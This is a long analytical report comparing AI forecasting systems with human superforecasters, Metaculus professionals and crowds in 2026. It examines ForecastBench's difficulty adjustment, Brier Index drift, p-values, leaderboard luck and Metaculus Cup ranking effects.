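Later work gives more reason for caution. *ForecastGym* (2026) tested the date filters of several search services and found leaks in all of them. Exa gave no date for 61% of its results, and its filter let those through. A Gemini model using Exa's filtered results scored 0.080, far better than any model or the market scored with evidence collected before the answers were known. The AIA team used different safeguards and unnamed search services, so its leakage could be much lower. Its live test in August 2025 made leakage impossible, but only 64 questions had resolved by the end of the month, and the comparison was with market prices, not superforecasters.

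## The 2026 claim that AI systems match superforecasters on ForecastBench

ForecastBench's live leaderboard rules out leaked answers, but the 2026 AI systems have answered none of the questions the superforecasters answered in July 2024. Any comparison between the two groups therefore depends on the benchmark's difficulty adjustment.

### From a clear gap to "statistically indistinguishable"

In October 2025, the best model, GPT-4.5, trailed the superforecasters by 0.020 Brier points. Bastani and colleagues noted that this gap was smaller than the 0.03-point improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. They extended the trend in a straight line and expected models to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They also opened the "tournament" leaderboard to outside teams, who could use any tools.

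*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reports that two outside entries had cut the gap to 0.017 by early 2026. One entry, from xAI, used a preview of Grok 4.20 that searched the web, ran code and made eight forecasts, which the team averaged. The other, from the forecasting company Cassi, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models. If the combined forecast differs a lot from the market price, a model reviews it. This review improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01, more than half the remaining gap.

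In March, four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and lists systems about ten days after they forecast. Good Judgment pointed out that by mid-April three of the four had fallen back below the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute says AI systems reached parity with superforecasters on dataset questions in May. On market questions, a Cassi system first overtook the superforecasters on 29 June, according to *The Copier Line*.

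The institute announced on 16 July that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters overall. Cassi's system was the closest, with a p-value of 0.41. Two xAI entries had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and a Google DeepMind entry had one of 0.14. Another 17 submissions were ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

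For dataset questions, ForecastBench estimates difficulty with a two-way fixed-effects model. It treats each score as a sum:

Brier score = forecaster effect + question effect + chance

The forecaster effect measures how inaccurate a forecaster is in general, and the question effect measures how hard the question is for everyone. The two can be separated because some forecasters answered both old and new questions. Suppose the average scores are as follows.

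| | 2024 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | none |
| Older model | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| New system | none | 0.14 |

The new system's raw score is 0.04 worse than the superforecasters'. The older model did 0.03 worse on the 2026 questions than on the 2024 ones, so the method treats the 2026 questions as 0.03 harder. Subtracting 0.03 from the new system's score gives 0.11, which is only 0.01 worse than the superforecasters' score. With real data, a program estimates the effects of all the questions and forecasters at once by finding the values that best fit the scores.

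The calculation is valid only if harder questions worsen everyone's score by the same amount. An older model could violate this assumption because its knowledge goes out of date, which would make new systems look better than they are. If outdated knowledge caused 0.02 of the older model's 0.03 decline, the 2026 questions would be only 0.01 harder. The new system's adjusted score would then be 0.13, and the system would be 0.03 behind the superforecasters instead of 0.01.

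ForecastBench reduces this problem by excluding a model from the difficulty estimates once it is more than a year past the end of its training data. The freeze values should also make outdated knowledge matter less. But under the one-year limit, no model could stay in the calculation from July 2024 to May 2026, when Cassi's leading entry made its forecasts, so the comparison has to rely on a chain of models whose periods in the calculation overlap.

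Errors build up along such a chain. If each link had an independent standard error of 0.004, three links would have a combined error of about 0.007. If slightly outdated knowledge biased each link by 0.003 in favour of newer systems, the total bias would be 0.009. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the institute warns that its extrapolation "grows less reliable over time".

Market questions have a simpler adjustment, because the market has already made a forecast of each one. On the tournament leaderboard, ForecastBench uses the market's own error as the measure of difficulty:

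Adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market price's Brier score

The price comes from the day the forecasts are due. If the price is 80% and the event happens, the market scores 0.04. Someone who forecast 90% scores 0.01, which gives an adjusted score of −0.03. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster did better than the market.

On the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions, their median forecast scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. Cassi's best entry had an adjusted score of −0.0220 on a different, later set of questions. Cassi is therefore 0.005 ahead in this comparison, which doesn't require a chain of older models.

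This method assumes that the market is equally hard to beat on both sets of questions. If prices became more accurate between 2024 and 2026, perhaps because more traders were using AI, the same lead over the market would take more skill in 2026, and the adjustment would understate the newer systems' skill. The result also depends on the mix of questions, because forecasters tend to look better relative to the market on questions where the market's error is larger. *The Copier Line* found that when the market's error rises by one point, the average forecaster's error rises by only about two thirds of a point.

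That could have helped the superforecasters if their 57 questions had been unusually uncertain. But reweighting the questions to match the full pool moved their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The mix of questions therefore explains little of the result on market questions, though the analysis did not test whether the markets themselves had improved.

The institute had good reason to adjust for difficulty in some way. In its simulations, the difficulty-adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking of forecasters, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores and 0.81 for Metaculus's peer score. But a simulation can't show how quickly real models go out of date, so the size of the error in the comparison with 2024 remains uncertain.

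### The Brier Index

ForecastBench now publishes its results as a Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

In March 2026 the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.086, which gives an index of 70.6. The best AI systems scored 0.103, which gives an index of 67.9. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, 2026) explains that a forecaster would get an index of 70.6 by assigning a probability of 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that didn't. The index is not the percentage of forecasts that were right. A forecaster who assigned 51% to every event that happened and 49% to every event that didn't would be on the right side of 50% every time but have an index of only 51.

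The index can reward exaggeration when there are few questions. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening. If she says 70%, her index will be 70 if it happens and 30 if it doesn't, for an average of 58. If she says 100%, her index will be 100 or 0, for an average of 70. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index always rewards honesty, but corrected this after two readers objected. The incentive to exaggerate is very small with even ten independent questions, and ForecastBench uses hundreds. The rankings stayed the same because ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before converting them to the index.

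Changing the scale from Brier scores to index values moved the projected date of parity with superforecasters from March to May 2027. Both projections used the same models and forecasts, and both extended a straight line through past results. The dates differ because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other.

### Why the superforecasters' index fell

The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. It fell because ForecastBench converts adjusted scores back to the usual Brier scale by adding the market's average error across all resolved questions in the pool, and this average changes as more questions resolve.

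| Market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market's average error across the pool | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' score relative to the market | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Published score (the sum) | 0.039 | 0.060 |
| Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The questions that resolved between April and August were harder for the market, so the average rose by about 37%. The same amount is added to everyone's score on any given day, so the order of the leaderboard doesn't change. But indexes from different months aren't comparable.

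This drift hides most of the progress that AI made on market questions. The best AI's index was 75.8 in April and Cassi's was 76.6 in August, which looks like a gain of less than one point. These index values imply that the April leader was about 0.002 worse than the market, while Cassi's entry was 0.022 better. On April's scale, Cassi would have scored about 81.5, against the superforecasters' 80.3.

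The drift also affects percentages. In April, Good Judgment wrote that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters', at 0.059 against 0.039. Converting the same forecasts with August's average would have given scores of about 0.079 and 0.060, a difference of 33%. The difference in Brier points is the same with either average, so it is a safer figure to quote.

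The overall index moved the same way. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) put the superforecasters at 68.9, down from 70.6 in March, and the best specialised AI systems at 68.8. The 68.9 is the score of the panel's median forecast, although Harford attributes it to "the typical superforecaster". The public panel scored 62.8, and ordinary language models without special tuning scored a little over 61. The claimed parity is therefore between purpose-built forecasting systems, some of which combine several models, and a group of superforecasters.

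### Why a high p-value does not show equality

The institute calculated its p-values by bootstrapping, or redrawing the data at random many times to see how much the result varies. Cassi's p-value of 0.41 means that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a result at least this unfavourable to Cassi about 41% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 41% chance they are equally accurate. A high p-value can come from a tiny difference or from data too noisy for a larger one to show.

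Some figures in *The Copier Line* give an idea of the noise. The confidence intervals for the superforecasters and Cassi on market questions imply a standard error of about 0.009 for each. Market questions make up half of the overall score, so these errors alone give the overall gap a standard error of

½ × √(0.009² + 0.009²) ≈ 0.006

If scores are roughly normally distributed, a one-sided p-value of 0.41 means Cassi trails by about 0.23 standard errors, or 0.001 Brier points. The 95% confidence interval would then run from Cassi leading by about 0.011 points to trailing by 0.013. The true interval must be wider because this calculation leaves out the dataset questions and any error in the difficulty adjustment.

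If Cassi's system were really 0.010 behind, half the gap of October 2025, a test with this standard error would miss the difference about half the time. But it would usually detect a gap of 0.017, as in early 2026, which is almost three standard errors. The July result is therefore fairly good evidence that AI had closed much of the gap, but it doesn't rule out a small remaining deficit. Showing that AI and superforecasters are practically equal would require an equivalence test.

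The evidence of parity is weaker for the xAI and DeepMind systems. With a p-value of about 0.15, they are roughly one standard error behind the superforecasters, or at least 0.006 points by the same calculation. The institute also described them as indistinguishable from superforecasters because it could not rule out equality at the usual threshold of 0.05. In its summary, it more carefully described the results as "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance".

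### Many entries and one human score

Superforecasters entered ForecastBench once, but AI developers can enter every two weeks and submit several systems each time. *The Copier Line* counted 527 sets of forecasts with enough resolved market questions to analyse. Having more entries makes it more likely that the best one was lucky.

Suppose that 20 systems are all truly 0.010 worse than the superforecasters. If chance affects their scores independently with a standard error of 0.005, the best of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors, or 0.009, better than that system's true skill, so the system will appear only 0.001 behind. In practice the effect is smaller, because chance tends to move the scores of systems that answer the same questions with similar models in the same direction. But developers who tune their systems to the leaderboard and try again have more chances to get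 a lucky score.

The institute makes new systems wait 50 days before they join the tournament leaderboard, so that a few lucky answers don't decide their rank. Its tests showed that the wait helps but doesn't remove the problem. On market questions, about 70% of the systems in the top quarter after 50 days stayed there. The three DeepMind systems that slipped back in April had appeared on the preliminary leaderboard, which has a much shorter wait.

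In July, 17 submissions were ahead of the superforecasters on dataset questions, so one lucky system is unlikely to explain the whole result. However, these results are not independent, because every system is compared with the same human score. If the superforecasters were unlucky in July 2024, every later AI looks better as a result, and only more human forecasts, not more AI entries, can correct for that.

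Some superforecasters had foreseen this problem. In February 2026, the institute published the fifth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a survey that includes AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some of the superforecasters who expected an early AI win thought it would mean little. One wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Others mentioned the age of the human forecasts and the large number of questions about weather, sport and finance, where quick access to data is a big advantage.

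Within five months, the best systems covered most of the last stretch, which another respondent had thought would be "brutally hard for AI". All three median dates now look late, but they were for AI beating the superforecasters, and by Harford's figures the best AI was still 0.1 index points behind them overall.

### What Good Judgment disputes

Good Judgment would lose business if its clients, which include governments and companies, came to believe that a cheaper AI system was as good. It also has ties to the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president, Philip Tetlock, co-led the original Good Judgment Project. Good Judgment calls the institute's staff colleagues and praises their openness about the benchmark's limits. Many of Good Judgment's objections are also among the institute's own caveats.

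Its main objection is that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with people who forecast once, in 2024. That comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment, which the institute also lists as a weakness. Even with a perfect adjustment, the superforecasters of 2026 may be better than those of 2024 because they can use AI for research, which Bastani and colleagues suggested in October 2025 might improve their accuracy. The July result could at most show that AI had caught up with superforecasters as they worked in 2024. A client choosing between an AI system and a human team today would want to know how well the team forecasts with today's tools.

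Good Judgment also repeats its complaints about updating and teamwork. Letting both sides update would favor the humans only if they used new information better than the systems did, and an AI that can reread the news every hour might gain more. The limits on teamwork handicapped only the humans, because Cassi's system could combine and review several forecasts.

The objection to the choice of questions is the hardest to answer with a statistical correction. Good Judgment takes its questions from people who have decisions to make, not from databases or forecasting sites. The institute regards market questions as the better test of human-like skill because they often concern unusual, one-off events. Good Judgment replies that many of them don't, and cites two of the institute's own examples: whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest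 July on record. *The Copier Line* adds that about half of the market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders consider them nearly settled.

ForecastBench uses such questions because it needs 500 every two weeks and has to score them automatically. Questions from governments and companies would be slower to write, and many would take years to resolve. But the format limits what a win can prove. Good Judgment notes that nobody would have hired superforecasters to predict a city's temperature next month, because weather models already do that. An AI that beats superforecasters on such a question might still be worse than the weather model.

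AI developers have also had two years to study the kinds of dataset questions used in ForecastBench, whereas the superforecasters first saw them in 2024. Preparing for a known test can produce real skill at its questions that doesn't carry over to others. The institute plans to update the dataset questions, which should show how much of the systems' success depended on familiarity. It also intends to add questions that are answered with a range of values, because all the current ones have yes-or-no answers and Good Judgment's clients often want other kinds of forecasts.

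Good Judgment also objects that the July announcement didn't mention that some models copy the market prices they are given. It cites a Financial Times test on interest-rate decisions in which an AI matched the market but didn't beat it. These points affect how to interpret a good score against a market, but they don't by themselves explain why Cassi's entry beat the market price by more than the superforecasters did.

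The company says it has not found AI equal to superforecasters in its own client work, but it describes the sample as small and gives no scores. It also cited Metaculus's quarterly competitions, saying that the professional forecasters led AI "by a large margin" in every one. That evidence has since weakened. Wilson reported that the professional team had only a small lead in the summer 2026 tournament, with a p-value of 0.935.

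### The new superforecaster round

Harford wrote in October that the institute was gathering more human forecasts, but by 5 December it had not published the design or any results of the round it had promised for autumn 2026. In November, Alexander, who had recently spoken to people at the institute, still relied on the July announcement.

If current AI systems and superforecasters answer the same questions on the same day, the comparison will no longer need a chain of older models. Researchers could also check the old method by using it to predict the gap between the two groups and then measuring that gap directly. Good Judgment expects less from the new round, warning that another one-off exercise would only "reset the clock". It would prefer a continuing competition in which both sides update their forecasts and decision-makers choose the questions. That would test something closer to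 paid forecasting work, but repeating the 2024 design would be enough to test the July claim.

A repeat would need to be larger, though. The superforecasters' results on their 57 resolved market questions imply that the difference between their score and the market's has a standard deviation of about 0.065 from one question to the next. If the difference between superforecasters and an AI varies by a similar amount, an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.010 would take

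(2.8 × 0.065 / 0.010)² ≈ 330

resolved market questions. The 2024 round had 90, and 33 of those were still open two years later.

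## Three human baselines on Metaculus: professionals, tournament entrants and the community

Metaculus gives bots and people the same questions at the same time, so it doesn't need a difficulty adjustment like ForecastBench's. Its bots can be compared with three groups of people, and each comparison gives a different result. In spring 2026, a team of the ten best bots finished almost level with a team of professionals. A simpler bot run by Metaculus came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the open Metaculus Cup, but also 33rd of the 54 who had answered most of the questions. In June, the best of Metaculus's simple bots was still slightly behind the combined forecast of the site's users.

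### How the bots compete with the Pros

Metaculus runs its bot tournaments under the name FutureEval. In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters also answered a random third of the questions, so the comparison between them and the bots covers 99 questions.

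The Pros had three days for each question, and the bots had the last hour and a half before it closed. The shorter window probably didn't handicap the bots much, because a program can do its research in minutes and can read news that came out after a Pro first answered. Metaculus scored the forecasts that stood when the question closed, so neither side could gain by updating for months afterwards. The Pros could read and discuss one another's forecasts, but Metaculus hid these from the bots so the bots could not copy them.

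Metaculus chooses the bot team by ranking the bots on their total score across the questions the Pros did not answer and taking the top ten. If it ranked them on the shared questions, the team would include bots that had just been lucky there. The selection still involves some hindsight because the ranking uses results from the same season, so nobody could have named the ten bots in January. Metaculus picks the Pros, by contrast, on their earlier records.

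Metaculus then combines each team's forecasts using the same method. On yes-or-no questions, it takes the team's median forecast. On multiple-choice questions, it takes the median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%. On numerical questions, it averages the probability distributions that the forecasters submit.

### Six seasons of scores

The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score against the Pro team. A negative score means the Pros did better.

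| Season | Bots in the team | Score | 95% confidence interval | Score on yes-or-no questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 9 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | 1 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | 10 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | −9.8 |
| Q2 2025 | 10 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | −14.8 |
| Spring 2026 | 10 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | −2.51 |
| Summer 2026 | 10 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | – |

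The summer interval is an estimate calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reported on 1 December. The late-2024 "team" had only one member because an earlier selection rule allowed teams of any size up to ten and picked the size that had done best on the other questions. So that season's comparison was between the median of ten Pros and a single program.

A head-to-head score is 100 times the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so an average score converts back into a typical ratio:

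Q2 2025: e^(−20.03/100) = 0.82

Spring 2026: e^(−1.25/100) = 0.99

In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team typically gave the actual outcome 82% as much probability as the Pro team did. By spring 2026 the figure was 99%. If the Pros gave 60% to something that happened, a typical bot-team forecast would have been 49% in 2025 and 59% in 2026. Gaps of similar size can arise on events with a true chance of 50%. A forecaster who randomly answered 21% or 79% would trail a perfect one by about 20 points, and one who answered 42% or 58% would trail by about 1.3.

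Much of the bots' apparent decline relative to humans up to mid-2025 came from a change in the questions. The first two seasons had only yes-or-no questions, but in 2025 Metaculus added numerical and multiple-choice ones. On multiple choice, the bots scored −37.5 in the first quarter, as Wilson and Bash reported, and −32.9 in the second. On yes-or-no questions alone, they scored between −8.9 and −14.8 in the first four seasons, a range that chance could easily produce with samples this small.

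The Pros may also have improved. After a year of working together, they told Metaculus that learning to work as a team and borrowing one another's methods had helped them more than AI tools. Meanwhile, other bots improved relative to a Metaculus bot that ran GPT-4o throughout, with only small changes to its prompt and news source. That bot fell from 4th of 55 in the first season to 82nd of 96 in the fourth. AI forecasting can therefore improve without gaining on the Pros, because this human baseline can improve too.

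The bot team gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, about four standard errors and too much to put down to luck. The change in the mix of questions explains little of the gain, although the number of multiple-choice questions fell from 17 to 9. With the same average score on each type of question, the 2025 bots would have scored −18.7 on the 2026 mix instead of −20.0.

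Better models are a more likely explanation. Among the independent bot makers who answered Metaculus's spring survey, the ten with the best results all used GPT-5.2 or a later model. Scaffolds also improved. Metaculus gives all its own bots the same short prompt, and the best of them fell from 2nd in the second quarter of 2025 to 18th in spring 2026 as other developers' more elaborate systems overtook it. The survey can't separate these causes, because none of the 33 correlations Metaculus tested remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

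### What the Pros did better, and how luck hides it

Metaculus looked more closely at the bot and the Pros in late 2024 and found that both were well calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. The Pros were much better at telling events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Their average forecast was 44 percentage points higher for events that happened than for events that didn't, compared with 26 points for the bot.

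Some of the bot's errors came from bad information. It gave a 3% probability that Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of 2024, based on a market value of $1.2 trillion. The real value was $3.6 trillion, and the Pros gave a probability of 72%. Nvidia didn't finish first, so the bot gained 124 points from its mistake. Over 96 questions, that added about 1.3 points to its average for the season, as much as the gap between the two teams in spring 2026.

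The move from −1.25 in spring to −0.26 in summer may not reflect a real change, since Wilson found it was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.784). The summer score is also less precise, with an estimated interval nearly twice as wide. Its p-value of 0.935 isn't directly comparable with the 0.247 published for spring, because the spring test was one-sided. The two-sided equivalent would be 0.49.

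Pooling the two 2026 seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a score of about −1.0 and a 95% interval from −4.1 to 2.1. These results are consistent with either team being slightly better, but not with the Pros leading by 20 points, as they did in mid-2025, or even by half that.

### Nine Pros above every bot, two teams almost level

In spring 2026 Metaculus also ranked the Pros and bots as individuals on the 99 shared questions. Pros took the first nine places. The bots GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas came tenth and eleventh, and the last Pro came twelfth.

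The two teams can be placed roughly on the individuals' scale because, with this many participants, the difference between two forecasters' average peer scores nearly equals their head-to-head score. GreeneiBot2 averaged 20.5 and trailed the Pro team by 4.5, which puts the Pro team at about 25.0. The bot team trailed the Pro team by 1.25, which puts it at about 23.7.

| | Average peer score, spring 2026 |
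|---|---|
| Best Pro | 25.3 |
| Pro team (estimate) | 25.0 |
| Bot team (estimate) | 23.7 |
| Average of the ten Pros | 22.6 |
| Highest-ranked bot | 20.5 |

By this estimate, the bot team would have ranked fourth among the individual Pros, although none of its members would have ranked above tenth. Combining forecasts put the Pro team 2.4 points above its average member and the bot team 3.2 points above its highest-ranked member. The bot team's lead over its average member was larger still, since four of the ten bots ranked outside the top 20. The estimate is rough because GreeneiBot2 missed five of the 99 questions.

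The bots probably gained more from averaging because the Pros had already read one another's forecasts and corrected some of the errors that averaging would otherwise have cancelled. Each Pro's individual score also includes the benefit of discussing the question with nine other experts, while each bot worked without the rest of its team. The individual ranking therefore doesn't show how ten Pros would have done alone.

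According to Metaculus, the Pro team had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but the result was nearly a tie because many of the bot team's wins were by larger margins. For example, if the Pros had won 63 questions by 10 points each and the bots had won the other 36 by 14 points each, the bots' average margin would have been −1.27 points.

Such lopsided wins are possible because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* gives the example of an early 2025 question on whether a Metaculus bot would finish in the top 100 of that quarter's Cup. The two bots in the Cup were 277th and 299th at the time, so the Pros gave a probability of only 0.7%. The bots' forecast was 81%, partly because their searches had failed to find the current rankings. One of the two bots reached the top 100. Under the head-to-head formula,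 the bots gain 475 points on that question, enough to cancel out a Pro lead of 10 points on each of 47 others.

The type of question mattered in spring too. The bot team led by 3.5 points on numerical questions but trailed by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on multiple choice. The 2.5-point gap is more relevant than the overall 1.25 to anyone who only needs yes-or-no probabilities, although it comes from just 63 questions.

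The bots may have done well on numerical questions partly because of how they enter forecasts. A person has to shape a distribution by hand on a screen, while a program can submit a distribution of any shape. When the answer had to be a whole number, some developers had their bots put all the probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without better knowledge of the answer. Metaculus converted such questions to a different format when it noticed the problem.

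### What changed in summer

The teams were about as close in summer 2026 as in spring, but the individual ranking changed a lot. Pros took the top four places, but the number of pros in the top ten fell from nine to six, while the number of bots rose from one to four.

Individual bots may well have caught up with individual Pros. However, the number of bots had also risen from 173 to 274, and a larger field is more likely to contain a few lucky ones. Metaculus had given the same warning about the spring ranking, where the uncertainty was already large. The best Pro's average score was 25.3 (95% interval 18.9 to 31.7), and GreeneiBot2's was 20.5 (14.4 to 26.5). Rankings can shift by a few places without any change in skill, so the team scores are better evidence of the bots' progress.

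### How many bots to combine

The choice of bots can affect the result as much as the choice of people. In spring 2026, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, but the scores were too noisy to show which size was best. Scores worsened as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at about fifty.

In the summer results, the ten best bots scored −0.26, but Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, slightly worse than the bot team in the third quarter of 2024. The same season could therefore support a claim of parity or of a clear human lead, depending on whether "AI" means the ten best bots or every bot that entered.

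This is the opposite of what Metaculus found with its human users, whose full crowd did better than the five best forecasters in it. One likely reason is that weak bots resemble one another more than weak human forecasters do. Metaculus ran more than a third of the spring bots, all with the same prompt, and eleven of those used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search tools. If many bots make the same mistake, it shifts the median.

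Adding members can also lower a group's score when one bot is much better than the rest. On the questions that only bots answered in late 2024, the best bot scored 29.0 alone on Metaculus's baseline scale, while the median of the top ten scored 26.3. Metaculus suggests that future tests look for bots that complement one another instead of adding the next-best bot on the leaderboard.

### The Metaculus Cup and its two denominators

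The Metaculus Cup is an open tournament with new questions every week and a prize pool of a few thousand dollars. Bots can enter alongside people and, like them, update their forecasts. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, gives the ranks of the site's own simple bots in three Cups, both among all entrants and among those who answered more than 75% of the questions.

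| Cup | Model behind the bot | Rank among all entrants | Rank among regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th of 551 (top 7%) | 37th of 51 (top 73%) |
| Fall 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23rd of 539 (top 4%) | 23rd of 42 (top 55%) |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33rd of 1,130 (top 3%) | 33rd of 54 (top 61%) |

The bot's rank in each Cup is the same in both columns, so everyone who beat it was a regular participant. In summer 2025, 36 of the other 50 regulars finished ahead of the bot, but none of the 500 people who had answered fewer questions did. It is therefore accurate to say either that the bot did better than 93% of entrants or that it did worse than most regular participants.

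This happens because the Cup adds up peer scores and counts a skipped question as zero. In a Cup with fifty questions, a bot that averages 3 points and answers all of them finishes with 150. A person who averages 12 points but answers only ten finishes with 120 and ranks below the bot, even though she beat the other forecasters by four times as much per question. Most people who answer one or two questions end up near zero, so even a slightly above-average forecaster can pass hundreds of them by answering everything. Bots get this advantage automatically because they can run without breaks.

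The number of casual entrants can reverse an apparent trend. From fall 2025 to spring 2026, the bot's position among all entrants improved from the top 4% to the top 3%, while its position among regulars slipped from the top 55% to the top 61%. The total number of entrants doubled, but the number of regulars grew by only twelve.

The smaller group, the regulars, is also biased. People who keep answering all season are probably keener and more skilled than those who drop out, and some may have stayed because they were doing well. A rank among regulars therefore compares the bot with committed hobbyists rather than typical forecasters. That rank is still the better guide to accuracy because the regulars all answered most of the same questions as the bot.

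Cup entrants can also copy other forecasts in a way that the Pro comparison doesn't allow. Once Metaculus reveals the Community Prediction on a question, any human or bot entrant can move towards it. A high rank may therefore reflect good use of other people's forecasts as well as good forecasting.

### The 2026 Cups and the role of luck

Specialised bots have done much better in the Cup than Metaculus's simple ones. A bot from Preseen, the company that de Neufville works with, came third in the spring 2026 Cup, and people took the first two places, according to Astral Codex Ten. In the summer Cup, the leading bots did better still. These were the standings on 20 August, about a week before the fall Cup opened:

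| Place | Entrant | Total peer score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes (bot) | 660.6 |
| 2 | Human | 620.6 |
| 3 | Human | 587.6 |
| 4 | cassi (bot) | 556.7 |
| 5 | manticAI (bot) | 533.0 |

These scores could still change as the last questions resolved. The fall Cup, which Metaculus lists as running until 1 January 2027, has no winner yet.

These results are good evidence that the best bots now compete with the best entrants, but they can't establish who is most skilled, because a Cup has only about fifty questions. In the spring Pro comparison, which had 99 questions, most individual averages had 95% margins of error of six to nine points. With fifty questions, the margins would be about nine to thirteen points.

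Two good forecasters tend to gain on the same questions, so the difference between them varies less than that. As a rough guide, the difference between the Pro and bot teams in spring had a standard deviation of about 18.2 points from one question to the next. Over fifty questions, the difference in total score would have a standard error of

18.2 × √50 ≈ 129 points

On 20 August, the first and fifth entrants were 128 points apart, or about one standard error. Two equally skilled forecasters would often finish that far apart by chance. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since single forecasters vary more than teams of ten. However, Cup scores average over the whole time a question is open, which could make them steadier.

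One question can change a rank noticeably. Wilson and Bash found that the simple bot in the early 2025 Cup rose from 34th to its final rank of 25th when Metaculus scored a question about the bots' own performance in that Cup. The bot had forecast that question much better than the human entrants. The Cup had only 42 questions, and the bot did much worse than the crowd on some of the others.

A repeated result would be more convincing than a single high finish. Alexander noted in July that few of the spring Cup's top ten were then in the summer Cup's top ten. Some of this turnover may have come from people who didn't enter both Cups, but luck playing a large part would also produce it. De Neufville thinks AI is now close to the best human forecasters, but he compares Cup results to exhibition matches.

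### The Community Prediction and the FutureEval leaderboard

The Community Prediction, Metaculus's recency-weighted median of its users' forecasts, is much harder to beat than a typical Cup entrant. Its average peer score on the main site was 14.8 in Metaculus's spring 2026 analysis, up from the 12.9 reported a year earlier.

FutureEval's leaderboard compares individual language models with this crowd and with the Pros. Metaculus runs each major model with a fixed prompt on most of the site's open questions. The program searches for news, has the model make five forecasts and submits a combination of them. The shared prompt makes the models easier to compare, but none of them has a scaffold designed to bring out its best performance.

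The models don't all answer the same questions, so Metaculus estimates a skill score for each by comparing it with the others on the questions they share. It sets GPT-4o's score at 0. If one model beats GPT-4o by 10 points, and a newer model beats that one by 5, the newer model's score will be about 15, even if it and GPT-4o had no questions in common. Like ForecastBench, Metaculus guards against outdated models. It does this by counting only the forecasts from a model's first year on the site.

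In June 2026, the leaderboard's main scores were as follows.

| | Skill score |
|---|---|
| Pro baseline | 36.0 |
| Community Prediction | 22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0 |

The leaderboard shows the top two scores without names. This report takes them to be the Pros and the Community Prediction, in that order, because *AI Forecasting in 2026* puts the best model about 16 points behind the Pros and close to the community. The best model was therefore about 3 points behind the Community Prediction. Metaculus says its skill scores are roughly comparable to ordinary peer scores, so the model typically gave the actual outcome about 97% as much probability as the community did, and 85% as much as the Pros.

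Lu's *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* reports that the best models of 2025 did worse than experts but better than the crowd. The leaderboard also places them below experts, but not above the crowd. The leaderboard is more reliable for comparisons with the crowd, because Metaculus calculates its human baselines from questions that both people and bots answered and keeps adding new questions.

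Two differences help explain why the leaderboard shows a 16-point deficit to the Pros when the teams nearly tied in the spring 2026 tournament. The leaderboard scores one model at a time, while the tournament combines ten bots. The leaderboard also leaves out the benefit of a good scaffold, which *AI Forecasting in 2026* estimates at 5 to 11 peer-score points per question, based on the top five bots of fall 2025. Adding that to Claude Opus 4.5's score would give 24.5 to 30.5, above the community but still below the Pros.

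The leaderboard is also slow to reflect progress. Its top three models in June had all come out in late 2025, while nine of the ten best independent developers in the spring survey were already using GPT-5.4. The human baselines are averages that go back to when Metaculus tested its first models, so they could be too low or too high for today's forecasters.

Metaculus extrapolates the trend linearly and expects a simple bot to match the Pros in about June 2027. The best models had been gaining about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, they would close the smaller gap to the Community Prediction in just over three months, so a model released in about March 2026 would match the crowd. This projection assumes that the models improve steadily and that human scores stay the same. The crowd's score may well not stay the same, because its members can read the bots' research.

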